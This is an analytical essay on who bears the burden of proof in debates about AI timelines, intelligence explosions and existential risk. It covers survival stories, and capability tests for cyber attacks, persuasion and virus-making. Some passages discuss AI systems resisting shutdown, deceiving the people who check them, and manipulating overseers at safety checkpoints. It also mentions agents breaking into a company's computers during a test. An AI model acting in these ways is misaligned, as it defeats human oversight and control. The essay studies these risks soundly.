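Measuring effort in something other than years changes the estimate more. Davidson expected the number of researchers and the amount of computing power to grow quickly, so the years up to 2036 would contain a large share of all the effort ever made. His central estimate is 8% if trials measure researchers' work and 15% if they measure computing power. He gave these two versions and the calendar version an initial weight of 30% each, and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Together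 they produced his overall figure of 8%.

A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer posted on LessWrong, calls the approach useless because a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Davidson argues in his report that nobody has to take the trials literally. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 means even odds that AGI takes at most 299 years of effort, and people can have opinions about that. But they still need a reason to choose 300 years over 100 or 1,000, which the rule doesn't provide.

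The rule is more useful for showing how little the failures prove. If someone initially put the yearly chance of AGI at 1 in 300, 64 failures would lower it only from 0.33% to 0.27%. Anyone who thought in 2021 that AGI by 2036 was much less likely than 5% must have been relying mainly on something other than those failures, such as an initial belief that AGI would take many centuries.

Karnofsky concluded that his own forecasts didn't face an enormous burden of proof, and the arithmetic supports this. Moving from Davidson's 13% chance of transformative AI by 2060 to Karnofsky's 50% takes a likelihood ratio of about 7, and moving from 20% by 2100 to two-thirds takes a ratio of 8.

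These priors are now mainly of historical interest. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the simple rule's estimate for 2036 would have dropped from 4.2% to 11/379, or 2.9%. Meanwhile, AI has gone from failing almost all of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving almost all of them. The rule excludes such evidence by design, and Davidson lists this among its weaknesses.

It is harder to say how far the evidence should move anyone. To go from 8% to 50% on AGI by 2036, someone needs evidence that is about 11.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Suppose today's test results were certain if AGI was coming by 2036 and had a one in three chance otherwise. The ratio would then be 3, which raises 8% only to 21%. People who think skill at technical problems has little to do with general intelligence will put the ratio even lower, while those who think the two go together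 will put it much higher.

### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against the singularity hypothesis, which is a bolder claim than Karnofsky's forecast. According to this hypothesis, AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, so someone could accept his whole case and still expect transformative AI this century.

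Thorstad puts the burden of proof on believers because of the growth they predict. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Thorstad describes it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and approaches infinity at 18 months. Many things grow rapidly for a while, but this growth has to continue across several orders of magnitude. Thorstad says it isn't enough for believers to show that such growth is physically possible or that the evidence doesn't rule it out.

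The maxim about extraordinary claims is one of his five reasons for doubt. The other four are about growth:

- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to over 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one.
- A single bottleneck can slow everything. If engineers could speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but not the remaining tenth, it would become at most ten times faster.
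- Resources and the laws of physics set limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction.

The maxim shouldn't count as a separate reason, because it applies only if the prior is low, and only these four points would make it low.

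Thorstad then examines two defences of the hypothesis. Chalmers relies on the thesis that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI could design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 73rd new generation would be a thousand times as intelligent as the original. As evidence, Chalmers says that Turing's design ability was only a relatively small amount greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it concerns design ability, which isn't the same as intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer.

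Bostrom's defence, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), uses a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality, and recalcitrance is how much effort the next unit of improvement takes. Suppose an AI system's contribution to the design effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, I grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate of improvement is proportional to I², and I becomes infinite in finite time.

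To support falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposes that computing capacity doubled every 18 months while the effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, because the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014 and the industry kept up the pace only by spending vastly more on labour and capital. He thinks some of Bostrom's remaining arguments are plausible but too modest, such as the argument that AI could be trained on the entire Library of Congress. He thinks the others, such as the suggestion that one clever software insight might be enough, only restate the hypothesis.

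Thorstad is right that neither defence meets the burden of proof. But he also writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which doesn't follow from the failure of two arguments for it. His case against the hypothesis depends on the four points about growth, and there are good replies to some of them.

### If ideas get harder but researchers multiply

The best reply accepts that ideas get harder to find, then asks whether AI adds research effort even faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of innovation, which can be written as

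growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

A is the efficiency of AI algorithms and R is research effort. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much adding effort helps.

Suppose λ is 1 and doubling A also doubles R, because the same chips can now do the work of twice as many AI researchers. If β is 0.5, progress becomes 1.4 times harder while the effort doubles, so growth speeds up by 41%. If β is 1.5, progress becomes 2.8 times harder and growth slows by 29%. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but only the second fits Thorstad's conclusion.

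So he needs numbers as well as his comparison of research to a pond that is running out of fish. Bottlenecks strengthen his case, because research effort may not double when A does. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), tasks that only humans can do hold research back unless their share shrinks quickly enough.

His point about computing power is weaker than it looks because it depends on how people measure intelligence. In chess, for example, every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Intelligence has no natural unit, so the claim that it grows linearly means little until somebody chooses and justifies a scale. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem because the strength of their feedback loop doesn't depend on the scale they use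 for capability.

Another reply, in *Rebooting the singularity*, is that a weaker version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. For example, an acceleration that stalled after three years wouldn't meet Thorstad's definition, but it could still give governments very little time to react. This seems to be the strongest reply to Thorstad, because it holds even if explosive growth doesn't last.

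### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress could now sustain its own acceleration, which means that it would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In their model this happens if

return on research effort × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

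They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, so the return on effort is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Its past relationship with computing power gives about 6.5 for the effect of better algorithms. The effect of capability on research effort must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

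Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Its Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). The loop needs 15% a point, which would have made the engineers about nine times as productive, so on these figures it has a little over half the strength it needs.

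Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, surveyed technical workers, and the top of the range was a twofold gain, which would be only about 4% a point. Research output also rises by less than coding speed, because research needs experiments as well as labour.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Using that figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may also be growing faster, which would mean that each unit of effort yields less and the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is better evidence that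 the question has become close than that the answer is no.

The trend points towards acceleration. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues say the feedback appears to be strengthening, and their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

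They think it is more likely to come first in tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as making code run faster. That might produce only a brief burst of progress. If training a model takes two processes that cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. Further progress then depends on the other process, which may need the kind of judgement that AI still lacks.

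Outsiders may also find it hard to tell when an acceleration has begun. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements can start to amplify each other before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be rapid without this amplification. The pace of progress is therefore weak evidence for or against a feedback loop.

All this should raise the prior for some acceleration well above what was reasonable when Thorstad wrote. It gives much less support to a model in which intelligence approaches infinity in 18 months, which is still an extraordinary claim.

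### Does the burden fall on whoever predicts a break?

People who expect AI to keep improving often say that the burden of proof is now on anyone who predicts a slowdown. This is reasonable for the near future. If a trend has held for 16 years, Laplace's rule gives it about a 6% chance of ending next year, so someone who says it will end then should have a specific reason. But the same rule gives a 23% chance that it ends within five years and a 48% chance within 16, so someone who is confident that it will continue until the 2040s also needs a reason.

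To judge whether a trend will continue, it is more useful to know what drives it than how long it has lasted. Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, held for decades, but transistors that are already close to the size of atoms can't keep shrinking. If the computing power used to train leading AI models keeps growing about fivefold a year, it will be some 3,000 times greater in five years, and companies will have to pay for the chips and find the electricity. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A sceptic who points to these limits has given evidence for a slowdown, and the believer then has to explain how companies will get past the limits or why better algorithms will compensate.

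It is also often unclear which forecast extends the trend. One person expects the economy to keep growing by a few percent a year, and another expects AI to keep improving until it can do most work. Both are extrapolating a trend, but they may not both be right. An intelligence explosion would also break a trend, since steady exponential progress would have to become faster than exponential. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, gave a median of 8%. These probabilities are low enough that a person who confidently predicts such a jump should have to argue for it, but getting from 8% to even odds takes a likelihood ratio of 11.5, not one in the thousands.

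AI companies have most of the evidence about whether their systems are speeding up their own development. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. If a company asks outsiders to prove the case either way, the outsiders can fairly ask to see those figures first.

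## Who must prove that AI could or could not become dangerous?

Someone can accept that advanced AI is coming and still doubt that it will be dangerous. Sceptics usually put the burden of proof on the people who predict catastrophe. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, did this in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He asked people who fear that AI will kill everyone what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how we would know that we were entering a danger zone. He said these questions go mostly unanswered, apart from the reply "You can't prove it won't happen!"

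He is right to reject that reply, which is an argument from ignorance. His demand for a test is only partly fair, because nobody can directly test whether AI will destroy humanity. But the prediction depends on smaller claims that people can test, such as whether AI systems resist shutdown or deceive the people who check them. Anyone who predicts catastrophe should say which results would make them less worried.

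Andreessen also makes a claim that needs support. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him as calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is not a living being that evolved to struggle for survival. A chess program has no survival instinct, but it protects its queen because it is more likely to win with one. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues explain in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that an AI system with almost any goal would have a similar reason to keep itself running. A lack of evolved drives therefore isn't enough to make AI systems safe, though this argument doesn't show that real systems will behave this way.

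Other sceptics, including Dean Ball, have asked how AI would cause extinction. The question is reasonable, but it can't always be answered in detail. A beginner can predict losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will decide the game. But that prediction is supported by many past games between beginners and grandmasters, and there is no comparable record for AI and humanity.

Sceptics also object that the proposed mechanisms for catastrophe involve many steps, and that catastrophe won't happen if any step fails. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, report this objection and reply that AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it grows more complex. That doesn't answer the objection, because present harms don't show that every later step will follow. A proper answer has to estimate how likely each step is.

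### Is the danger an ordinary claim?

Many sceptics add that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The forum post *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* replies that there is nothing extraordinary about the danger, which it derives from five premises:

1. AI keeps getting more intelligent.
2. More intelligence always helps.
3. Nobody knows how to align AI with human values.
4. Resources are finite, so an AI system that acts in the world will compete with people for them.
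5. Nobody can stop an AI system once it is more intelligent than people.

The post concludes that "AI will ruin us" is the ordinary claim and "AI will be safe" is the extreme one. One reader objected that everybody thinks their own conclusions follow from the evidence, so by this standard no claim would seem extraordinary to the person making it. Readers also doubted the premises, arguing that AI might not improve forever and that companies can't sell a system that ignores what its users want, so commercial AI has to be aligned at least well enough to be useful. The fifth premise also assumes much of what the argument is supposed to prove.

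The much weaker claim that a more capable agent may be dangerous is an ordinary one. A company checks its new accountant's work without suspecting her, because she could do a lot of damage, and nobody asks it for extraordinary evidence first. But if the company accused her of planning to steal, it would need evidence about her in particular.

People often try to get from the weak claim to a strong one by comparing AI to a new species. AI Impacts, a research group, includes this comparison in a list of ten arguments that AI is dangerous. In this argument, humans dominate other animals because we think and coordinate better, and AI will dominate us because it will be like a species that does both better than we do. The group also lists counterarguments. Our dominance may come more from knowledge that people have built up and shared over generations than from the intelligence of any one person.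 And elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will dominate us, but they do little to rebut the weak claim that it could.

### Four ways humanity could survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask the sceptics for a mechanism instead. They begin with an argument that has two premises:

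1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

If both premises are true, AI will destroy humanity, so anyone who expects us to survive must expect at least one premise to be false. "Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening humanity's survival. "Destroy" covers extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover a world in which AI governs but people still run their private lives. The argument covers the next few thousand years.

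A survival story is an account of how one of the premises turns out to be false. Cappelen and his co-authors think there are four main survival stories, and they describe serious obstacles to each.

In the technical plateau scenario, AI never becomes extremely powerful because the science is too hard. Attempts to prove human-level AI impossible have failed, so they do little to support this scenario. AI would also have to stop improving at a fairly low level, because millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy might be dangerous enough even without superintelligence. Some people expect a plateau because they think larger language models won't learn to plan, or because developers will run out of human text for training. Those problems could delay progress for decades, but the barrier would have to last for millennia.

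In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful. Governments would have to agree that the danger is real, give up the rewards and trust their rivals to do the same. An accident might persuade them, but only if it was large, clearly the fault of AI and hard to prevent by adjusting the system. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, yet cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them. Cappelen and colleagues point out that none of their examples of people learning from accidents has shaped a technology for a thousand years.

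In the alignment story, AI becomes extremely powerful but destroying us wouldn't serve its goals. It wouldn't need to care about us, since a system interested only in obscure mathematics might leave us alone. But mathematics takes computers, and computers take resources that people also want. The system might also resist people's attempts to control it. If it flew off into space, developers would go back to work on a system they could use. Cappelen and colleagues add that companies will train AI workers to put their employer's success first, which will bring AI into conflict with other people. This is a weaker obstacle, because human employees also put their employer's success first, and that rarely leads them to kill anyone.

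A reader of the list from AI Impacts partly supports the alignment story. Today's models learn from human writing and companies sell them as assistants, so they understand human motives quite well. This makes a machine less likely to do something terrible because it misunderstood a request, though a system can understand what people want without sharing their goals.

In the oversight story, some powerful systems do have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect them and switch them off. Any safeguard can fail, including human inspectors and shutdown switches, and small risks add up over time. If the chance of destruction is one in 1,000 each year, the total chance is about 3% over 30 years and 95% over 3,000 years. Keeping it below 5% for 3,000 years would require an annual risk of less than about one in 58,000. AI might help to improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect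 periods in which new AI abilities outpace the safeguards. Their case is much weaker for someone who asks only about the next 30 years.

Many sceptics already rely on one of these stories. Swoboda and colleagues examine the popular argument that people would pass several checkpoints before AI could destroy them, and could intervene at each. For example, people would decide whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give it access to weapons and whether to shut it down. Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one", which relies on a cultural plateau. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI that was wiping them out and turn the computers off, which relies on oversight. (He has since become more worried, mainly about malicious use.)

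Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could rely on checkpoints once a superintelligence exists, because it could manipulate the people in charge of them. The checkpoint argument also shows at most that people *could* prevent a catastrophe. A sceptic who is confident that people will prevent one must still explain why competing companies and governments would all stop in time.

### How confident does an optimist have to be?

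Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. This is fair to a sceptic who is confident that it will, but less fair to one who has only said that the arguments for catastrophe are weak, which isn't a forecast. In a commentary on their paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes the approach as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways out. Most people in the debate assume that humanity will survive and look for ways it might not, but neither assumption is evidence about whether it will.

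The approach is more useful as a way to check whether someone's beliefs fit together. Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so

chance of destruction = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

where each f is the chance that one story fails, assuming that the stories before it have failed.

| Chance that each story succeeds | Chance that each fails | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 66% |
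| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 30% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.01% |

The chances don't have to be equal. One of the paper's examples is someone who gives a technical plateau a 10% chance, a cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. For this person, the chance of destruction is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 22%. Another gives each story a chance of between 5% and 25%, which puts destruction between 32% and 81%. (The paper has 24% for the lower figure, apparently by mistake.)

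Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, for example at least 5%, and that getting below this takes strong confidence in particular stories. If you think there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves us, then to bring the risk down to 5% you need a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works if neither plateau does. But two stories with a 50% chance each give a combined chance of 75%, and two with about 55% each give 80%. So you can get below 5% while thinking that each story is only slightly more likely than not to succeed.

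Ball's figure of around 0.01% for a deadly AI takeover is much harder to justify, because in this model he would need to give every story a 90% chance of success. He could say that he meant a much shorter period than thousands of years, which would make both plateaus more plausible, but he would still have to say which stories he was relying on.

### How the choice of steps changes the answer

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides a route to catastrophe into six premises and multiplies their probabilities. The result in 2021 was about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised. Six premises with a probability of 61% each would also give about 5%.

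The two methods are more alike than they seem. If one of Carlsmith's premises is false, the catastrophe he describes doesn't happen, so every premise has a corresponding survival story. Both methods multiply probabilities, and people can lower the estimated risk by adding steps. Someone who gives every step a 50% chance will put the risk at 6% with four steps, 1.6% with six and 0.1% with ten.

Dividing a step in two shouldn't change the overall probability. If AI has a 50% chance of becoming extremely powerful, and you divide this into two equally likely steps, each should have a probability of about 71%. A sceptic who keeps adding steps without raising the probability of each will make almost any catastrophe look impossible. Someone who wants to make catastrophe look likely can combine several doubtful steps into one that sounds plausible.

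Another mistake is to treat the steps as independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that controlling AI is hard, in which case each of the four survival stories has a 90% chance of failing. Otherwise it is easy, and each has a 10% chance of failing. Considered alone, each story has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying those chances gives 6%. But the true chance that all four fail is

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%

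which is five times as high. The formula from Cappelen and colleagues avoids this by asking how likely each story is to fail once the earlier ones have failed. Someone who answers these questions properly will become more pessimistic with each failure, because it suggests that the problem is hard. It is easy to forget this and write down 50% each time.

Success in one story can also undermine another. Cappelen and his co-authors imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Since the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, the survivors might have agreed to a ban. This might suggest to some people that regulators should leave safety rules loose and wait for an accident, but Vredenburgh objects that this would treat its victims as a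 mere means of saving others.

Both methods can also leave something out. Omitting a survival story makes the estimate of risk too high. For example, several hostile AI systems might keep each other in check indefinitely. If a fifth story has a 50% chance of success when the other four have failed, including it halves the estimate. The estimate is too low if a route to catastrophe is missing, and Vredenburgh thinks the model of survival stories does omit one.

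She draws on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a nuclear war. In an accumulative one, many small changes weaken society until a shock brings it down. Her example is a financial crisis. No single bank plans it, but over many years interdependent banks reduce their reserves, until a shock they would once have survived spreads through the whole system. AI could contribute to a similar collapse if governments, armies and companies all came to depend on it without adequate safeguards.

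On this view, a technical plateau might not save us, because AI systems that never became extremely powerful could still do the damage. If a plateau has a 50% chance of occurring and gradual harm destroys humanity in one in ten of those cases, this adds five percentage points to the risk, raising the 6% estimate to about 11%. Accidents would also be less likely to prompt a ban, since society would seem to cope with every shock until it was too weak to survive one. Vredenburgh recommends monitoring the resilience of society as a whole, much as central banks run stress tests. Anyone who raises this possibility still has to show that the damage would amount to extinction or a near-total loss of autonomy, because people usually recover from financial crises.

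### If nobody can predict what AI will do

All these estimates assume that people can put useful numbers on the future of AI, which the economist Tyler Cowen doubts. In his March 2023 Marginal Revolution essay *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he writes that almost everyone alive has lived in a bubble without truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to end this. He responds to predictions of catastrophe with "radical agnosticism". He thinks that nobody can foresee where such a change will lead and that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely.

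The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea how something will go, "it'll be fine". He says people had long reasoned this way about when AI would arrive. They had no idea, so they assumed it was far away, and then it progressed faster than most of them expected.

Alexander is right that "it'll be fine" doesn't follow from uncertainty. If you find an unlabelled bottle in a garage, not knowing what is in it is no reason to drink it. Catastrophe also isn't necessarily unlikely just because each specific scenario is unlikely. If there were 100 equally likely scenarios and 20 of them ended in catastrophe, each would have a 1% chance, but the chance of catastrophe would be 20%.

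Cowen could answer that he never said AI would be fine, only that nobody should be confident of disaster. This is a better position, but the same uncertainty applies to the benefits of AI, so it can't show that we should go ahead. He does have other reasons. According to the episode description in Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks people who worry about AI need to make a more convincing case. He also thinks they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state to deal with a risk that is far from certain.

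Our ignorance is also not evidence that catastrophe is likely. Someone might put the chance at 50% because AI either destroys us or doesn't, but the same method gives 25% if the future is divided into destruction, stagnation, modest progress and utopia. Not knowing what is in a bottle in a garage doesn't make the chance of poison 50% either. A better estimate would use what people usually keep in garages. Estimates of the danger from AI likewise have to come from evidence about AI, competition between developers and how well safeguards work.

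Some of that evidence may be available even if the distant future is unpredictable. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* points out that engineers don't need to know how nuclear power will change society over the next century to warn that a particular plant design might melt down. Cowen's agnosticism is therefore a stronger objection to thousand-year forecasts than to warnings about a particular system. But such a warning requires knowing how the system could fail, and nobody yet understands AI systems as well as engineers understand reactors.

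### Do people disagree about facts or about standards?

If people disagreed about AI mainly because they had different facts, sharing the facts would help. In *Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in Lex Fridman Podcast interviews recorded between 2018 and 2026. They used language models to extract the premises behind each guest's conclusions and sort them into five types. They then used the models to compare optimists with pessimists and identify root disagreements, which would remain even if an optimist and a pessimist settled their other differences.

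For existential risk, the models compared about 9,200 pairs of opposing arguments and found that the conclusions conflicted in 82% of them.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. Guests talked most about current facts, but most of their root disagreements were about causes and forecasts. Podcast guests aren't typical of experts or the public, and the language models used in the analysis may have misclassified some disagreements. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't check how the models classified the disagreements. Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, in which opposing experts discussed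 AI risk for months, also traced their disagreements mainly to causes and forecasts.

We can't tell from the study how much of the dispute is about standards of proof, because none of its five types covers them. Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. One says this is too low to justify regulation, and the other says it is too high to allow development. They agree about the forecast and may agree about how bad extinction would be, but they disagree about who has to prove what, and how convincingly.

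One finding does fit the idea that pessimists feel they have the burden of proof. They supported their conclusions with an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimists. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists on the podcast may have felt compelled to argue at greater length. The difference is small, though, and predictions of catastrophe may take more steps to explain.

One of the study's main examples also seems to involve a dispute about standards. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, concludes that catastrophic risks are overstated and can be managed through gradual development and countermeasures. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, concludes that controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Koçak and colleagues trace the conflict to three factual questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough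 for safety measures to keep up, whether people could recover from a failure, and whether past success with countermeasures is a good guide. But Yampolskiy also compares the task to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years or more, while LeCun asks only that people can manage the risks. Someone could agree with Yampolskiy that safety can never be guaranteed and with LeCun that the risks are manageable.

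## What do tests and incidents show about dangerous powers?

By late 2026, sceptics who had asked for evidence instead of scenarios had some to examine. Researchers had tested whether AI can attack computer networks, change people's minds and help beginners make a virus. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into a real company's computers during a test that went wrong.

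Anyone who argues from this evidence to a catastrophe has four things to show:

- **Ability:** the system can do the harmful thing.
- **Tendency:** it would do it, either unprompted or because someone asked.
- **Opportunity:** it can get the access it needs, and nobody stops it in time.
- **Scale:** the harm would be large and hard to reverse.

Even strong evidence that an AI can cause harm doesn't show that it tends to. A sceptic needs to refute only one of the four claims, but should say which one. Fears about misuse require less evidence about the AI itself, because the tendency to cause harm comes from the criminal using it.

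### Attacking a computer network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the Anthropic model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

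A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. This is weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5, because if the two were equally good, chance alone would put Mythos Preview at least that far ahead nearly one time in five. But the newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

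One complete attack shows that the model is capable of it. An attacker who succeeds 30% of the time and can try five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. That assumes a failed attempt doesn't hurt later ones, which was true in the simulation because nobody was defending the network and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the security team.

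AISI also told the model to attack and gave it network access, so the test shows nothing about the model's tendency to attack and little about its opportunity to do so. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has network access. A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that AI could defeat a well-run bank's defences. But it is no longer plausible that AI can only help with isolated steps while a human expert runs the attack.

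The ability has also grown quickly. AISI estimates the length of the longest security tasks, measured by the time an expert would need, that models can complete at least 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI can't say by how much, because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI doesn't treat the trend as a forecast.

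### Persuading people

Human oversight is less reliable if AI can manipulate the overseers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again.

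The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat unrelated to politics did. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
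| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching, against a slowed-down AI | 0.0 |

For the last row, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly a debater's length and speed. In the first study it had answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. So its lead seems to come from supplying more information faster, and a sceptic can fairly say that this doesn't amount to a superhuman understanding of the human mind. That is less reassuring in practice, because chatbots outside experiments don't have these limits.

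AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

AI's power to persuade was limited in these experiments. Of the people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of humans, so AI failed to win over about half of them. They also had nothing to lose by changing their minds, unlike an engineer whose job is to keep a dangerous system locked down. The experiments don't show that AI could persuade that engineer, but they do show that skilled humans won't always win a written argument with AI.

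### Helping beginners make a virus

The sceptics' best evidence comes from a biology laboratory. AISI says leading models have far surpassed PhD-level experts on its written biology questions, but adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help a PhD researcher gives in the lab.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 participants the internet and leading AI models without safety filters, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Participants then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

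Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI often gave its users incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

This is good evidence against the view that a model with expert-level test scores turns a beginner into an expert. It is much weaker evidence that AI doesn't help at all, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a rise in the success rate from roughly 7% to 12%.

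Such a result should change people's views only slightly. A trial like this would find no significant difference about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if AI made no difference, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.67. By Bayes' rule, someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should still give a 40% chance that AI doubles the odds.

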